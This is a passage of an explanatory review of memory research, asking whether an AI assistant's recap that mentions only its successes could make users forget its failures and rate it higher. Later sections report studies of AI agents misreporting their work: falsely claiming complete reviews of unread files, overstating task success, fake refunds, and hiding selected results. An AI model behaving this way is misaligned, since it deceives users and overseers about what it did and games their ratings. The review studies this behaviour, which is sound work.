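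Two more experiments, also with 128 students each, produced the same reversal without a long wait. All the students studied two lists and were tested on the first. Between the lists, some were told to forget the first list, while others spent a minute imagining and sketching their childhood home.

| Between study and recall | Five words, recalled first | Five words, recalled by listeners after the other ten |
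|---|---|---|
| Three-minute wait | 39.4% | 24.4% |
| One-day wait | 21.9% | 36.3% |
| Instruction to keep remembering the list | 35.6% | 16.3% |
| Instruction to forget the list | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| One minute of counting backward | 40.6% | 26.9% |
| One minute of imagining the childhood home | 23.8% | 38.1% |

Abel and Bäuml explain the reversal by context reactivation. Memories become harder to recall as people's surroundings, thoughts and mood change. Recalling one word from the list partly brings back the context in which the person learned it, and that context serves as a cue for the other words. Soon after study, the original context is still active, so recall has little context to restore, and inhibition and blocking determine the result. After a day, or a minute spent thinking about a childhood home, the benefit of restoring the context outweighs these effects.

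The effect can reverse within 20 minutes of study. Kriechbaum and Bäuml (2023), in *The critical importance of timing of retrieval practice*, varied the time between study and practice for people who did the retrieving themselves. Practice two minutes after study caused forgetting of the unpracticed items, practice after eight to 14 minutes made little difference, and practice after 20 minutes improved recall of them. Bäuml and Kliegl report that practice up to three hours after study can restore recall of unpracticed items to about its level right after study. Practice after two or seven days still helps, but reverses only part of the forgetting.

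Facilitation also requires less effort than forgetting. Bäuml and Dobler found it two days after study even when people restudied some of the items instead of retrieving them. Wallner and Bäuml (2017) found that retrieval and restudy helped equally ten minutes after study, in an experiment that used a daydreaming task to speed up the change of context. After 30 minutes, retrieval helped more than restudy, and difficult retrieval helped more than easy retrieval. Listeners who pay attention only to a speaker's fluency might therefore also benefit from a late account, although Abel and Bäuml did not test this.

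This benefit to the failures doesn't last as long as the benefit to the successes. Bäuml and Trißl (2022) fitted curves like the one above to recall over several hours. The value of *b* was about 0.01 for practiced items, but between 0.08 and 0.10 for both unpracticed items after practice and newly studied items. Over four hours at these rates, people lose roughly an eighth of the unpracticed items they could initially recall, but only 1% or 2% of the practiced ones.

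A late selective recap might therefore be nearly harmless if the user gives a rating right after it. In experiments with a recap lag of less than a day, practice helped unpracticed items about as much as practiced ones. But if the user waits several days, the revived memories of the failures will fade at the normal rate while the memories of the successes persist. The strengthened memories of the successes could then bias the rating, as they could after an early recap.

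### When an old memory still suffers

MacLeod and Macrae also tested a long recap lag in *Gone but Not Forgotten*, but their result doesn't fit this pattern. A 24-hour gap between study and practice reduced the forgetting but did not eliminate or reverse it.

Category names may be the reason. Wirth and Bäuml (2020) had people study words either alone or with a label, such as "bird–magpie", then recall some of them 15 minutes later. People who studied the words alone showed facilitation, but those who studied them with labels and saw the labels again showed forgetting. The labels had apparently brought back the study context by themselves, leaving only the harmful effects of selective retrieval. In another experiment, people spent a minute recalling their thoughts and feelings from just before the study phase, which also turned facilitation into forgetting.

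The order of a recap could therefore matter. A recap that opens with "Think back to your week in Denver" might restore the context before the user reads about any booking. Reading about the good bookings would then do little more to restore it, but they could still compete with the bad ones in memory. On the other hand, the opening may remind the user of the bad hotel before they reach the first good booking.

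Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward (2018), in *Towards Augmented Human Memory*, came closer than most researchers to testing an agent's recap. Participants toured a campus, where they saw objects in various places and heard a comment about each one. They then reviewed photographs of some of the objects, together with the names of the places. This improved their recall of those objects but impaired their recall of other objects from the same places. A campus scavenger hunt, in which people chose their own objects, gave the same result. Since the review included the place names, it may have restored the context of the tour, as Wirth and Bäuml's labels did. A daily recap with headings such as "Hotels" and "Flights" might do the same if the user thought of the bookings in those terms.

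The studies of September 11 and of personal memories raise a similar problem, because listeners showed forgetting for events that happened long before the conversation. Abel and Bäuml reply that a questionnaire in one study and written descriptions in the other had reactivated these memories before the selective recall began. Participants may therefore have had good enough access to the original context for inhibition or blocking to dominate.

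This explanation fits the personal memories better than the September 11 memories, because people studied the descriptions of their personal memories immediately before the speaker started. They answered the September 11 questionnaire a day before the conversation, and a day was long enough to produce facilitation in Abel and Bäuml's experiment. Another possible explanation for the result is that memories of September 11 are so vivid that any mention of it restores the context. Abel and Bäuml propose repeating both studies with different intervals between the reactivation and the selective recall.

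If this is right, the recap lag should be counted from when the user last went over the events, not from when they happened. For example, a user who has just filed a monthly expense report has gone over every booking from that month. A selective recap two minutes later could cause forgetting even of trips taken four weeks ago.

### Recap lag and rating delay together

Facilitation may be weaker for a month of travel than for a word list. People learn a list in one sitting, so all the words share a context, whereas ten bookings over a month have many contexts. Recalling the good flight to Denver should bring back the context of that trip and help the user remember the bad hotel there, but it may help much less with the missed connection in Chicago on a different trip.

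A late recap could also make household bills a poor baseline for comparison. Bäuml and Wallner (2020) found facilitation even when the practiced and unpracticed words belonged to different categories. If reading about good bookings also helps users remember that month's bills, their recall of the bills no longer shows what they would have remembered without a recap. An experimenter would then need another group of users who get no recap.

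The table gives the expected effect of a selective recap on the user's recall of the failures it omits, assuming that the user retrieves the successes while reading. "Untested" means that none of the experiments described here measured that combination, so the prediction is based on results for nearby combinations. The other cells are based on experiments with words, prose or similar material, not with an agent's successes and failures. Rating delays of more than a week are untested for every recap lag.

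| Recap lag | Rating within minutes | Rating hours later | Rating one day later | Rating one week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | Failures harder to recall | Somewhat harder | Usually little or no effect | No effect in some experiments, somewhat harder in others |
| 20 minutes to 3 hours | Easier to recall | Easier, but fading | **Untested:** probably slightly easier | **Untested:** probably little effect |
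| 1 to 7 days | Usually easier; may be harder if the recap restores the original context | **Untested:** probably easier, but fading | **Untested:** probably slightly easier | **Untested:** probably little effect |
| Several weeks | **Untested:** perhaps slightly easier, mainly for failures from the same trip | **Untested:** probably little effect | **Untested:** probably little effect | **Untested:** probably little effect |

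## When forgotten outcomes change a rating

A selective recap could make the bad hotel harder to recall without changing the user's score, because a user who has already made up their mind may not think about the bookings at all. If the user instead thinks back over the month before choosing a score, whichever bookings come to mind will influence it.

### Memory-based and on-line judgments

*The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment* (Hastie and Park, 1986) introduced the distinction between memory-based and on-line judgments. People make a memory-based judgment from what they recall, so their recall should match their conclusion. They form an on-line judgment as events happen, and what they can still recall later usually has little to do with it.

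Beauvois and Cambon (1997) describe how an on-line judgment develops. A person forms a judgment from one piece of information and revises it with each new piece, and may remember the judgment without the information behind it. Suppose the user starts the month with a high opinion of the assistant, lowers it after missing a flight because of the short connection, and raises it a little after a good weekend in Denver. By the end of the month, the user may have forgotten the missed flight but kept the lower opinion.

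People are most likely to judge on-line when they have a reason to, such as wanting to form an impression of someone (Lechuga, Gómez-Ariza and colleagues, 2012, *Memory dynamics and decision making in younger and older adults*). A user on a free trial, who will soon have to decide whether to keep the assistant, would probably judge each booking as it happens. A user who handed over the bookings to avoid thinking about them might have no opinion until the rating form arrives. Even this user would probably react to a missed flight, so on-line opinions should reflect large failures better than small ones.

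Memory and on-line judgment may be more closely related than early experiments suggested. Most of the evidence that they are independent comes from asking people to recall the original information. In *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, Moser (1992) argued that such recall is a poor measure of what people have in mind when they judge. He compared it with a measure based on what people generated themselves, and only the self-generated measure showed a link between memory and judgment. *Memory strategies mediate the relationships between memory and judgment* also reports a link when researchers measure memory more fully than Hastie and Park did. So the lack of a correlation between recall and ratings doesn't prove that memory played no part.

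### Which questions make users search their memory

Users who already have an opinion of the assistant can answer "How satisfied are you?" without recalling any outcomes. They have no ready answer to a question they have never considered. They also lack one when asked how many bookings went well or badly, because few people keep a running count.

A selective recap should have the most influence when a question makes the user search their memory but doesn't name the failures. The table gives predictions for four questions. None of the experiments described here compared these questions.

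| Question on the rating form | How the user probably answers | Likely influence of a selective recap |
|---|---|---|
| "How satisfied are you with your assistant?" | Reports an existing opinion, if they have one | Small, unless they have no opinion yet |
| "What share of this month's bookings went well?" | Recalls bookings and estimates | Large |
| "Would you trust it to plan a trip for your boss?" | Recalls bookings that seem relevant | Large, if they have never considered this |
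| "How was the hotel in Chicago?" | Recalls that hotel | Small, because the question is itself a reminder |

A general question therefore makes a selective recap more likely to affect the rating, because it doesn't remind the user of the failures. But it also lets them answer from an opinion that the recap may not have changed.

### Impressions that outlast the memories

In *Social metacognitive judgments*, Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2005) tested whether forgetting someone's good or bad traits changes how much people like them. In the first experiment, 96 students learned about four people from photographs and lists of ten traits. Five traits on each list were neutral. The other five were positive for two of the people, such as "loyal" and "helpful", and negative for the other two, such as "rude" and "selfish". The students expected they might have to play a game with one of these people later.

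After studying each person, the students rated how likeable that person was by marking a line 15.4 centimeters long. They then practiced retrieving either the person's neutral traits or unrelated words, such as the names of fruits. Five minutes later, they rated the person again and tried to recall the traits.

Practicing the neutral traits reduced recall of the positive traits from 43% to 34%, and of the negative traits from 51% to 40%. But the ratings hardly changed. For people with positive traits, the average mark went from 10.7 to 10.5 centimeters after practice and stayed at 10.8 without it, a difference that was not reliable. For people with negative traits, it went from 4.8 to 5.1 with or without practice.

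Practice had also raised recall of the neutral traits from 46% to 73%. If the students had based their ratings on the mix of traits they could recall, both this increase and the forgetting should have moved the ratings toward the middle of the line. Neither had a detectable effect. The number of positive or negative traits a student recalled was also unrelated to the rating, with correlations of −0.03 and 0.02.

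A second experiment, with 64 students, gave each person both positive and negative traits. The students again forgot some of both kinds, and the ratings stayed at about 7.7 centimeters in every condition.

The students might have remembered their first rating and repeated it. So in a third experiment, 40 students rated each person only once, after practice. They also read about behavior, such as "interrupts during a conversation", instead of traits. Practice reduced recall of the positive and negative behavior from 53% to 44%. The average rating was 11.0 with or without practice for people with positive behavior, and 5.6 against 5.5 for those with negative behavior.

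In the doctoral thesis *Retrieval-induced forgetting and judgements in impression formation*, Fernandes (2011) found much the same with ratings of honesty. People forgot traits in most of the experiments, but their impressions did not change significantly. The forgetting showed up in a separate behavioral task, but only when people did it before the recall test. When they did it afterward, the effect rebounded.

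These results are evidence against the idea that a selective recap can repair an opinion. But Storm and colleagues told the students to form impressions while they studied, and on-line judgments are most likely under those conditions. The results therefore apply more to a user who has been evaluating the assistant all month than to one who first thinks about its performance when the form arrives.

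Storm and colleagues concluded that only new information, not selective access to old information, can change an existing impression. A recap can give users new information as well as remind them of what they already knew. If a user learns from it that the assistant got them a free upgrade, the upgrade may improve their opinion, regardless of how well they remember the hotel. Storm and colleagues also left open whether repeated retrieval over a longer period might change impressions.

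### Choices people did not expect to make

Forgetting has had a clearer effect on decisions people didn't expect to make. In a 2006 experiment by Iglesias-Parro and Gómez-Ariza, which Lechuga and colleagues describe, people studied six attributes for each of two men, Antonio and Braulio. Three of each man's attributes would help him sell insurance by phone, such as "persuasive" or "nice voice", and three were irrelevant, such as "left-handed" or "sporty".

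People then practiced retrieving only the irrelevant attributes of one man. They knew only that there would be a memory test, but the experimenters next asked them to choose the better candidate for a job selling insurance by phone. People tended to choose the man whose attributes they had not practiced, and a later test showed that they had forgotten some of the other man's relevant strengths.

Lechuga and colleagues repeated this with 39 younger adults (aged 18 to 30) and 42 older adults (60 to 75). Half of each age group practiced retrieving the irrelevant attributes, and the other half read them aloud. In a pretest, 38 other students who could see all the attributes had split evenly between the two men, so neither was the better choice.

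| Practice and age group | Relevant attributes recalled, practiced man | Relevant attributes recalled, other man | Chose the other man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, younger | 21% | 43% | 84% |
| Retrieval, older | 26% | 38% | 50% |
| Reading aloud, younger | 40% | 35% | 55% |
| Reading aloud, older | 33% | 33% | 55% |

The younger adults who had practiced retrieval strongly preferred the candidate whose strengths they could still recall. There were only about 20 of them, so the true effect could be much smaller. The older adults forgot too, but their choices did not change. Lechuga and colleagues suggest that older people may form preferences while studying the candidates, and so rely less on memory when they choose. The study did not measure how people made their decisions, so this explanation remains a guess.

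Reading the attributes aloud strengthened people's memory of them but did not cause forgetting or a reliable preference. *Inhibition as an adaptive mechanism in memory-based choices* (Iglesias-Parro, Gómez-Ariza and Arias, 2009) had also reported no forgetting and no biased choices when the practice task did not make memories compete.

A selective recap could still affect a rating even if the user only reads it, because it strengthens memories of the agent's successes, which are highly relevant to the rating. These experiments didn't test that effect. They isolate the effect of forgetting, because the attributes people read aloud were irrelevant to the job, and remembering them better gave nobody a reason to prefer either man.

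Coman, Coman and Hirst (2013), in *Memory Accessibility and Medical Decision-Making for Significant Others*, tested something closer to a written recap. They invented a disease, Wheeler's syndrome, with four possible treatments, and asked students to imagine helping a friend, Laura, who had it. The students first learned three advantages and three disadvantages of each treatment. They then had seven minutes to read a brochure that gave either only the advantages or only the disadvantages of just two of the treatments, and marked whether each statement was an advantage or a disadvantage.

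The first experiment, with 24 students, tested only memory. After reading a brochure that covered a treatment's advantages, for example, the students recalled fewer of that treatment's disadvantages than they did for treatments the brochure left out. Reading the brochure did not reliably improve their recall of the statements in it. The students marked each statement, which may have made them retrieve what they had learned, so someone who only skims a brochure might not forget in this way.

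The second experiment, with 48 students, tested whether the forgetting affects decisions. This time the brochure left out the statements relevant to Laura's case and included only irrelevant ones, such as a treatment's suitability for people with an illness she didn't have. The students didn't get Laura's medical history until just before they chose a treatment, so they could not have worked out earlier which one suited her.

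Thirty-three students made choices consistent with what they were expected to forget, compared with the 24 expected by chance. For example, if the brochure had listed a treatment's irrelevant advantages, students were expected to forget its relevant disadvantages and be more willing to choose it. Among the 24 students who took a recall test, those who had forgotten more were more likely to make such choices, but the amount of strengthening did not predict their choices.

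A simpler explanation for these choices is that a brochure full of advantages may make a treatment look good, and one full of disadvantages may make it look bad, even if none of them applies to Laura. This would produce the same choices as the forgetting. The link between forgetting and choice in individual students counts against this explanation, but it is based on 24 people. The experiment with Antonio and Braulio doesn't have this problem, since "left-handed" doesn't make anyone look like a better or worse salesman.

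A list of six successes could raise the travel assistant's rating by making its failures harder to recall, and also simply by making the assistant look good. Coman and colleagues caution that they tested only one disease and don't know whether the effect on decisions would survive a long delay.

### Belief in individual statements

A recap might also change how much the user believes particular claims, such as "The hotels were convenient". Vlasceanu and Coman's *Mnemonic accessibility affects statement believability* (2018) tested this with statements about health. Princeton University's *To Dispel Myths, Redirect the Belief, Study Says* (2018) describes the procedure. People read 24 statements in four categories, 16 true and eight myths, and rated how much they believed each. They then heard a recording of someone recalling two true statements from each of two categories, and judged whether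 the speaker remembered them accurately. After a recall test, they rated all the statements again.

After hearing a recording of some of the statements, people believed those statements more. They became less likely to remember the other statements from the same categories, and also believed them less, whether they were true or false. The main study had 58 participants, and a replication had 88. The effects were modest, as belief rose by an average of 0.36 standard deviations for the statements in the recording and fell by 0.26 for the related ones. Moderately strong beliefs changed the most.

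Unlike the ratings of likeability, these ratings changed even though people had already rated the same statements. One reason may be that familiar statements seem truer. A statement that has become harder to remember may feel less familiar, and so less believable, even when it is printed on the page. An impression of a person combines many pieces of information and may not depend on how familiar any one of them feels.

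Vlasceanu, Morais and colleagues (2020), in *The Synchronization of Collective Beliefs*, checked whether such changes last. They tested 168 people in 14 groups of 12. Half the groups heard a recording with two true statements from each category, and the others heard none. Everyone then discussed the statements in a series of short online chats. The table shows how much belief changed in each set of groups, in standard deviations.

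| Statements | Right after the chats | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| In the recording | 0.72 higher | 0.52 higher |
| Related, but not in the recording | 0.58 lower | 0.41 lower (not significant, *p* = 0.066) |

Only 115 people completed the follow-up, so the weaker evidence for the related statements doesn't mean the effect had disappeared. The recording may not have caused the lasting changes alone, because people who had heard it talked more in the chats about the statements it contained. Users who discuss a recap with a partner or colleagues might reinforce its effects in the same way.

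A user has better evidence about their own hotel than these participants had about children's eyesight. A recap is unlikely to make them doubt that they missed a flight. But they may be less sure whether the room was noisy or whether the delay was the assistant's fault, and uncertain beliefs were the easiest to change in the study.

### How easily memories come to mind

A rating may depend on how easily people recall outcomes as well as which ones they recall. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic (Menon and Raghubir, 2003).

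When events are easy to recall, people usually recall more of them, so it is difficult to tell whether ease or content affects the judgment. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990) separated the two by asking 40 female students in Germany to describe either six or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively. Six examples were fairly easy to recall but 12 were hard, so the students asked for more examples had a harder time recalling them. The students then rated themselves on a scale from 1 (least assertive) to 10 (most assertive).

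Students who had described 12 of their own assertive acts rated themselves as less assertive than those who had described six (5.2 compared with 6.3), even though they had recalled more evidence of assertiveness. Among students who described unassertive acts, those who gave 12 examples rated themselves as more assertive than those who gave six (6.2 compared with 5.2). The students seem to have reasoned that if examples were so hard to find, such acts couldn't be typical of them.

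This pattern just missed statistical significance in the first experiment but reached it in a second, with 158 students. In a third, described by Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998), some people could blame their difficulty recalling examples on distracting music. They relied on the number of examples instead, and rated themselves more assertive after recalling 12 than after recalling six.

In the second experiment, Schwarz and colleagues told some students that other people had found the task easy, and told others that people had found it hard. This should have changed how much the students relied on their own experience, but it had no significant effect. More seriously, Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reports that the assertiveness experiment failed to replicate in a large, nationally representative sample, although the other 11 experiments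 repeated in the same project gave their original results. The effect of ease is therefore less certain than the effect of content.

If the effect is real, a selective recap could influence a rating even when the user eventually remembers every failure. In the study of September 11 memories, listeners took longer to confirm unpracticed details but did not make reliably more errors. A user who has to think for a while before remembering the bad hotel might conclude that the assistant rarely makes mistakes. By the same reasoning, asking users to list two things that went wrong would be safer than asking for ten, because most would struggle to find ten and that difficulty could raise the score.

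The experiment with music also suggests that strengthening memories has a limited effect. A user who has just read the recap may realize why the good bookings come to mind so easily, and give them less weight. Coman and colleagues similarly say that people who read their brochure may know they remember something because they just read it, and correct for this, but are less likely to notice what they have forgotten. The correction is probably harder a week later, when the user may no longer remember which bookings were in the recap.

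### Ten bookings and one score

A simple model shows how far a selective recap could shift a memory-based rating. Suppose the user's score follows the share of good bookings among all the bookings they can recall:

*share of good bookings = 6p ÷ (6p + 4u)*

Here *p* is the chance that the user recalls a given one of the six good bookings, and *u* is the chance for a given one of the four bad ones. Abel and Bäuml's first experiment provides some realistic values. Its listeners recalled 82.9% of practiced words, 49.1% of unpracticed words and 60.1% of control words.

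Without a recap, both chances are 60.1%, so the share is 60%, matching the assistant's true record. Strengthening raises *p* to 82.9%, and forgetting lowers *u* to 49.1%. The last column of the table converts the share into a score from 1 to 5, where 1 means the user recalls only bad bookings and 5 means only good ones.

| Effect of the recap | Good bookings recalled | Bad bookings recalled | Share that were good | Score |
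|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recap | 3.6 | 2.4 | 60% | 3.4 |
| Strengthening alone | 5.0 | 2.4 | 67% | 3.7 |
| Forgetting alone | 3.6 | 2.0 | 65% | 3.6 |
| Both | 5.0 | 2.0 | 72% | 3.9 |

With both effects, the assistant looks slightly better than one that made seven good bookings out of ten and sent no recap. The benefit of a selective recap depends on the assistant's record. At the same rates, an assistant with nine good bookings out of ten would gain about four percentage points, from 90% to 94%, while one with three would gain 12, from 30% to 42%.

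Suppose the user gives the score a week after reading the recap. In most of the word-list experiments, the forgetting had disappeared or become small by then, but the strengthening had lasted. If we remove the forgetting from the model, *u* returns to the control rate, and strengthening alone produces a share of 67%. About seven of the original 12 points of bias remain.

The bias could grow during the week, because ordinary memories fade. If the user could recall only 36% of the bad bookings by then, but still 82.9% of the good ones, the share would rise to 78%. That is close to a worst case, because it assumes that the recap perfectly preserves memory of the good bookings, which one quick reading is unlikely to do.

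Users may also weigh failures more heavily than successes. If a bad booking counts twice as much as a good one, the share is 43% without a recap and 56% with both effects. The assistant's score is lower than with equal weights, but the recap still raises it by about as much.

An existing opinion would reduce the bias. If the score depended equally on what the user recalls and on an accurate opinion formed during the month, the share would be 66% instead of 72%. If the score depended only on the opinion, as the likeability ratings seem to have done, the share would stay at 60%, and neither strengthening nor forgetting would affect it.

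The result also depends on the assumption that users compare successes with failures. A user who thinks only about what went wrong would recall 2.4 failures without a recap and 2.0 with one. Stronger memories of the good bookings wouldn't affect this user's rating, so the bias would come entirely from forgetting and would disappear when the forgetting did. A week after the recap, it might therefore be safer to ask users to name the failures they remember than to ask what share of their bookings went well.

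The model is only illustrative. Its rates come from word lists, and no one has measured them for users who read an agent's recap. People don't necessarily count up individual memories, either. *The effect of the amount of information and its relevance* (1986) reports evidence that people making memory-based judgments used what they had stored about someone as a single unit. A user might also know that the assistant made ten bookings, notice that they can recall only seven, and wonder about the other three.

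Even so, the calculation shows that if users judge by the mix of outcomes they can recall, a selective recap could bias their ratings just by making the successes easier to remember, without any retrieval-induced forgetting.

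## What agents' reports of their own work leave out

The calculation with ten bookings assumed that the assistant's recap mentioned all six good bookings and none of the bad ones. Most of the evidence on whether real agents report this way comes from studies of coding agents, which write and test software for a developer and send a report when they finish. Their reports leave out most of what they did and often don't disclose where the work fell short. But these studies mainly concern failures the developer had not seen and so could not forget.

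### Short reports and one-sided reports

Every report leaves something out, so a high rate of omission doesn't prove that a report is biased toward successes. Suppose the travel assistant's recap has room for only five of the ten bookings. A recap that mentions three good bookings and two bad ones is merely brief, while one that mentions five good ones is selective, even though both omit half of the bookings.

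To tell the brief recap from the selective one, a researcher has to sort the outcomes into successes and failures and compare what share of each the recap mentions. The brief recap mentions 50% of each, while the selective one mentions 83% of the successes and none of the failures.

The difference affects the rating. A brief recap would strengthen some memories of both good and bad bookings and could make the rest harder to recall. In the earlier model, good bookings would still make up 60% of those the user recalls, the same share as in the assistant's record.

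### One action in eleven

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of an agent's work appears in its final report. They used a public collection of 5,851 real coding sessions with automatic logs of every action the agent took, such as opening a file or running a command.

A language model split each report into claims. The researchers then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, using file names and commands where possible and a model's judgment elsewhere. On average, the claims matched 9.4% of the actions.

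This number depends heavily on how long the report is relative to the session. Each claim could match only one action, so a sentence like "I updated the booking form" would count as one action even if it summed up 20. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so a report of that length could cover at most 7% of such a session.

The second measure was how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. A model given only the report listed the actions it implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared this list with the log using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the list misses actions or includes wrong ones. The average score was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log, and the median was 0.14. Length affects this measure too, because a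 list of four correct actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59 actions.

If agents were leaving out failures in particular, reports on troubled sessions might be less complete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich write in their abstract that neither the share of the log left out nor the reconstruction score depended on whether the session later needed human correction, but their detailed results don't fully support this. Reports left out 1.6 percentage points more of the log when developers later changed or removed the agent's code, or about one more action in a session of 59. The difference was small but statistically reliable. The researchers compared the reconstruction score only with how far the agent had strayed from its plan, and found no relationship.

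The reports had one systematic distortion. When an agent strayed from the plan it had announced, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log, so a developer could wrongly think the agent had followed the plan. But straying from the plan did not make later corrections more likely, so this distortion doesn't necessarily hide failures.

The study therefore shows that reports are brief. It can't show whether they favor successes, because it didn't sort the actions by whether they went well.

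### Files that nobody opened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied one specific shortcoming that an honest report should mention. They gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, five tasks that each required reviewing between 100 and 519 files or documents. One task was to check mathematical proofs, and another was to audit the security of a billing service. Each task's files fit within every model's memory limit, and the researchers prompted each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

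The researchers checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Another model then compared each report with this record.

| What the report told the user about an incomplete review | Share of the 774 incomplete runs |
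|---|---|
| Falsely claimed that the review was complete | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds misleading. Together they made up between 59% and 96% of incomplete runs, depending on the model.

Brevity can't explain most of this. An agent that was only trying to be brief would say nothing about coverage, but the agents falsely claimed a complete review nearly twice as often as they said nothing. They had also been asked about scope, and admitting a gap takes no more words than denying it.

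Only the silent reports resemble a selective recap, which contains no false statements. Some models stayed silent much more often than others. Grok-4.6 did so in 66% of its incomplete runs and made a false claim in 10%. Claude Opus 5 never stayed silent, but it made a false claim in 59% of its incomplete runs. A developer who penalized only false statements would have rated Grok-4.6 as more honest than Claude Opus 5, although Grok-4.6 admitted the gap less often.

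Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the material under review. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users at least knew about the gap.

Having agents delegate parts of the review to other agents did not solve the problem. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. But the share of incomplete reviews that had misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%.

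These rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they measured only one type of failure. Within those limits, the study gives good evidence that agents' omissions tend to make their work look more successful.

### Claims the records don't support

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied false and unsupported claims, which they call unfaithful, in the same collection of sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. In a random sample of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one such claim.

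To classify the errors, they used cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent said a plugin should start normally after testing it with a simulated service, but it froze when the user tried it |
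| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for missing sound without ruling out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new version healthy because of a check on the old one |

Overstated success was by far the most common category, but the way cases were selected probably inflates its share. Users have much more reason to object when a feature doesn't work than when an agent has done more than it reported.

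Yang and colleagues also built a tool called FaithDetector, which compares each claim in a report with the record of the agent's work. They compared it with the same underlying model given a simple request to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the simple request, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful, compared with 79%. Averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims, its F1 score was 93%, compared with 80%. In one report, only FaithDetector caught the agent's false claim that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", when the page had a "Load more" button.

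Neither method would detect a problem with the travel assistant's selective recap, because everything in it is true. Yang and colleagues measured false claims in reports, not omissions, so their study can't directly establish one-sided omission. It does show that false claims often accompany real achievements. In the largest subgroup, with 110 claims, the agent had usually done part of the work and then described all of it as finished.

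### The closest cases to a selective recap

Agents in other fields also report success after failing. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of either. In a set of tasks with everyday apps, such false reports made up 76% of failures among the types of agent that explicitly signal when they are done. A false report gives the customer a false belief about the booking, whereas a selective recap leaves the booking out.

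Research agents provide a closer match. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study by Owen in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Without the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. This is one-sided omission in the strict sense, because the agents reported real successes and left out worse related results.

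*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) suggests that the problem extends beyond one case. It lists 498 instances of omitted limitations and 625 of overclaiming among the failures of eight research agents. A fair test for one-sidedness would also need to count how often the agents left out strengths.

| Study | Evidence that reports are brief | Evidence that omissions favor success |
|---|---|---|
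| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Strong | None, because actions were not sorted into good and bad |
| Smyth and colleagues | None; they checked only what reports disclosed about coverage | Strong for unread files, but only on five demanding tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | None; they checked only the claims that reports made | Indirect, because most of the challenged claims overstated success |
| Owen, as described by Alfaqeeh and colleagues | None | Direct, but from one case study |

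### Why these omissions would rarely cause forgetting

A developer who gives an agent a task and only reads its final report has no memory of the files the agent skipped, just as the travel user never knew about the overpriced train ticket. Leaving those files out of the report could still raise a rating, but not through retrieval-induced forgetting.

The timing also differs, because coding agents usually write their reports at the end of a task, before the user has tried the result. The person whose plugin froze discovered the problem after reading that it should work, so the report could not have weakened a memory of the failure. A recap at the end of the month could weaken that memory, because the user would already remember the frozen plugin and the agent could mention five features that worked while leaving the plugin out.

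We don't know whether agents would do this. Their habit of overstating success might carry over to monthly recaps, but they may report differently when the user already knows about the failures. A false claim is riskier when the user can recognize it, so an agent might prefer omitting a failure to lying about it. But a user who remembers the failure may notice the omission.

### Recaps of events people lived through

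Many apps send people reminders of their own past, and some lean toward pleasant events. The Daily Dot reports that Facebook's On This Day feature let users filter out particular people and dates, and quotes a researcher saying that most of what people post is positive to begin with. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction and Reflection of Positive Experiences through Resurfacing Laughter-indexed Everyday Moments*, built a system that detects laughter in recordings of a person's day and later shows them those moments. Twelve people used it for three weeks and valued moments they probably wouldn't have recorded themselves. The study examined how people engaged with the moments they saw, not what happened to their memory of the rest of the day.

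Scientific American's *How Facebook Learns While You Forget* argues that Facebook's reminders could cause retrieval-induced forgetting, but this is an inference from laboratory research. No study appears to have tested whether a weekly digest or year-in-review feature makes people forget the events it leaves out or changes how they rate the product.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people reviewed photographs of things they had done. In *Facilitation and impairment of event memory produced by photograph review* (Koutstaal, Schacter and colleagues, 1999), 48 younger and older adults did 36 small activities, such as tracing a boomerang or hammering a nail. Two days later, half looked at photographs of actors doing 18 of those activities and tried to remember doing them. They went through the photographs three times, with ten-minute breaks. The other half copied drawings.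 Twenty minutes later, everyone tried to recall all 36 activities.

Cinel and colleagues, whose campus experiments also used photographs, retested some participants after a week. The table's last column applies each set of recall rates to the ten bookings, with the same model as before. Without a recap, the share is 60%.

| Experiment and time of test | Reviewed | Not reviewed | Control | Share of recalled bookings that were good |
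|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koutstaal and colleagues, 20 minutes after review | 81% | 34% | 52% | 78% |
| Campus tour, about 15 minutes after review | 80% | 53% | 60% | 69% |
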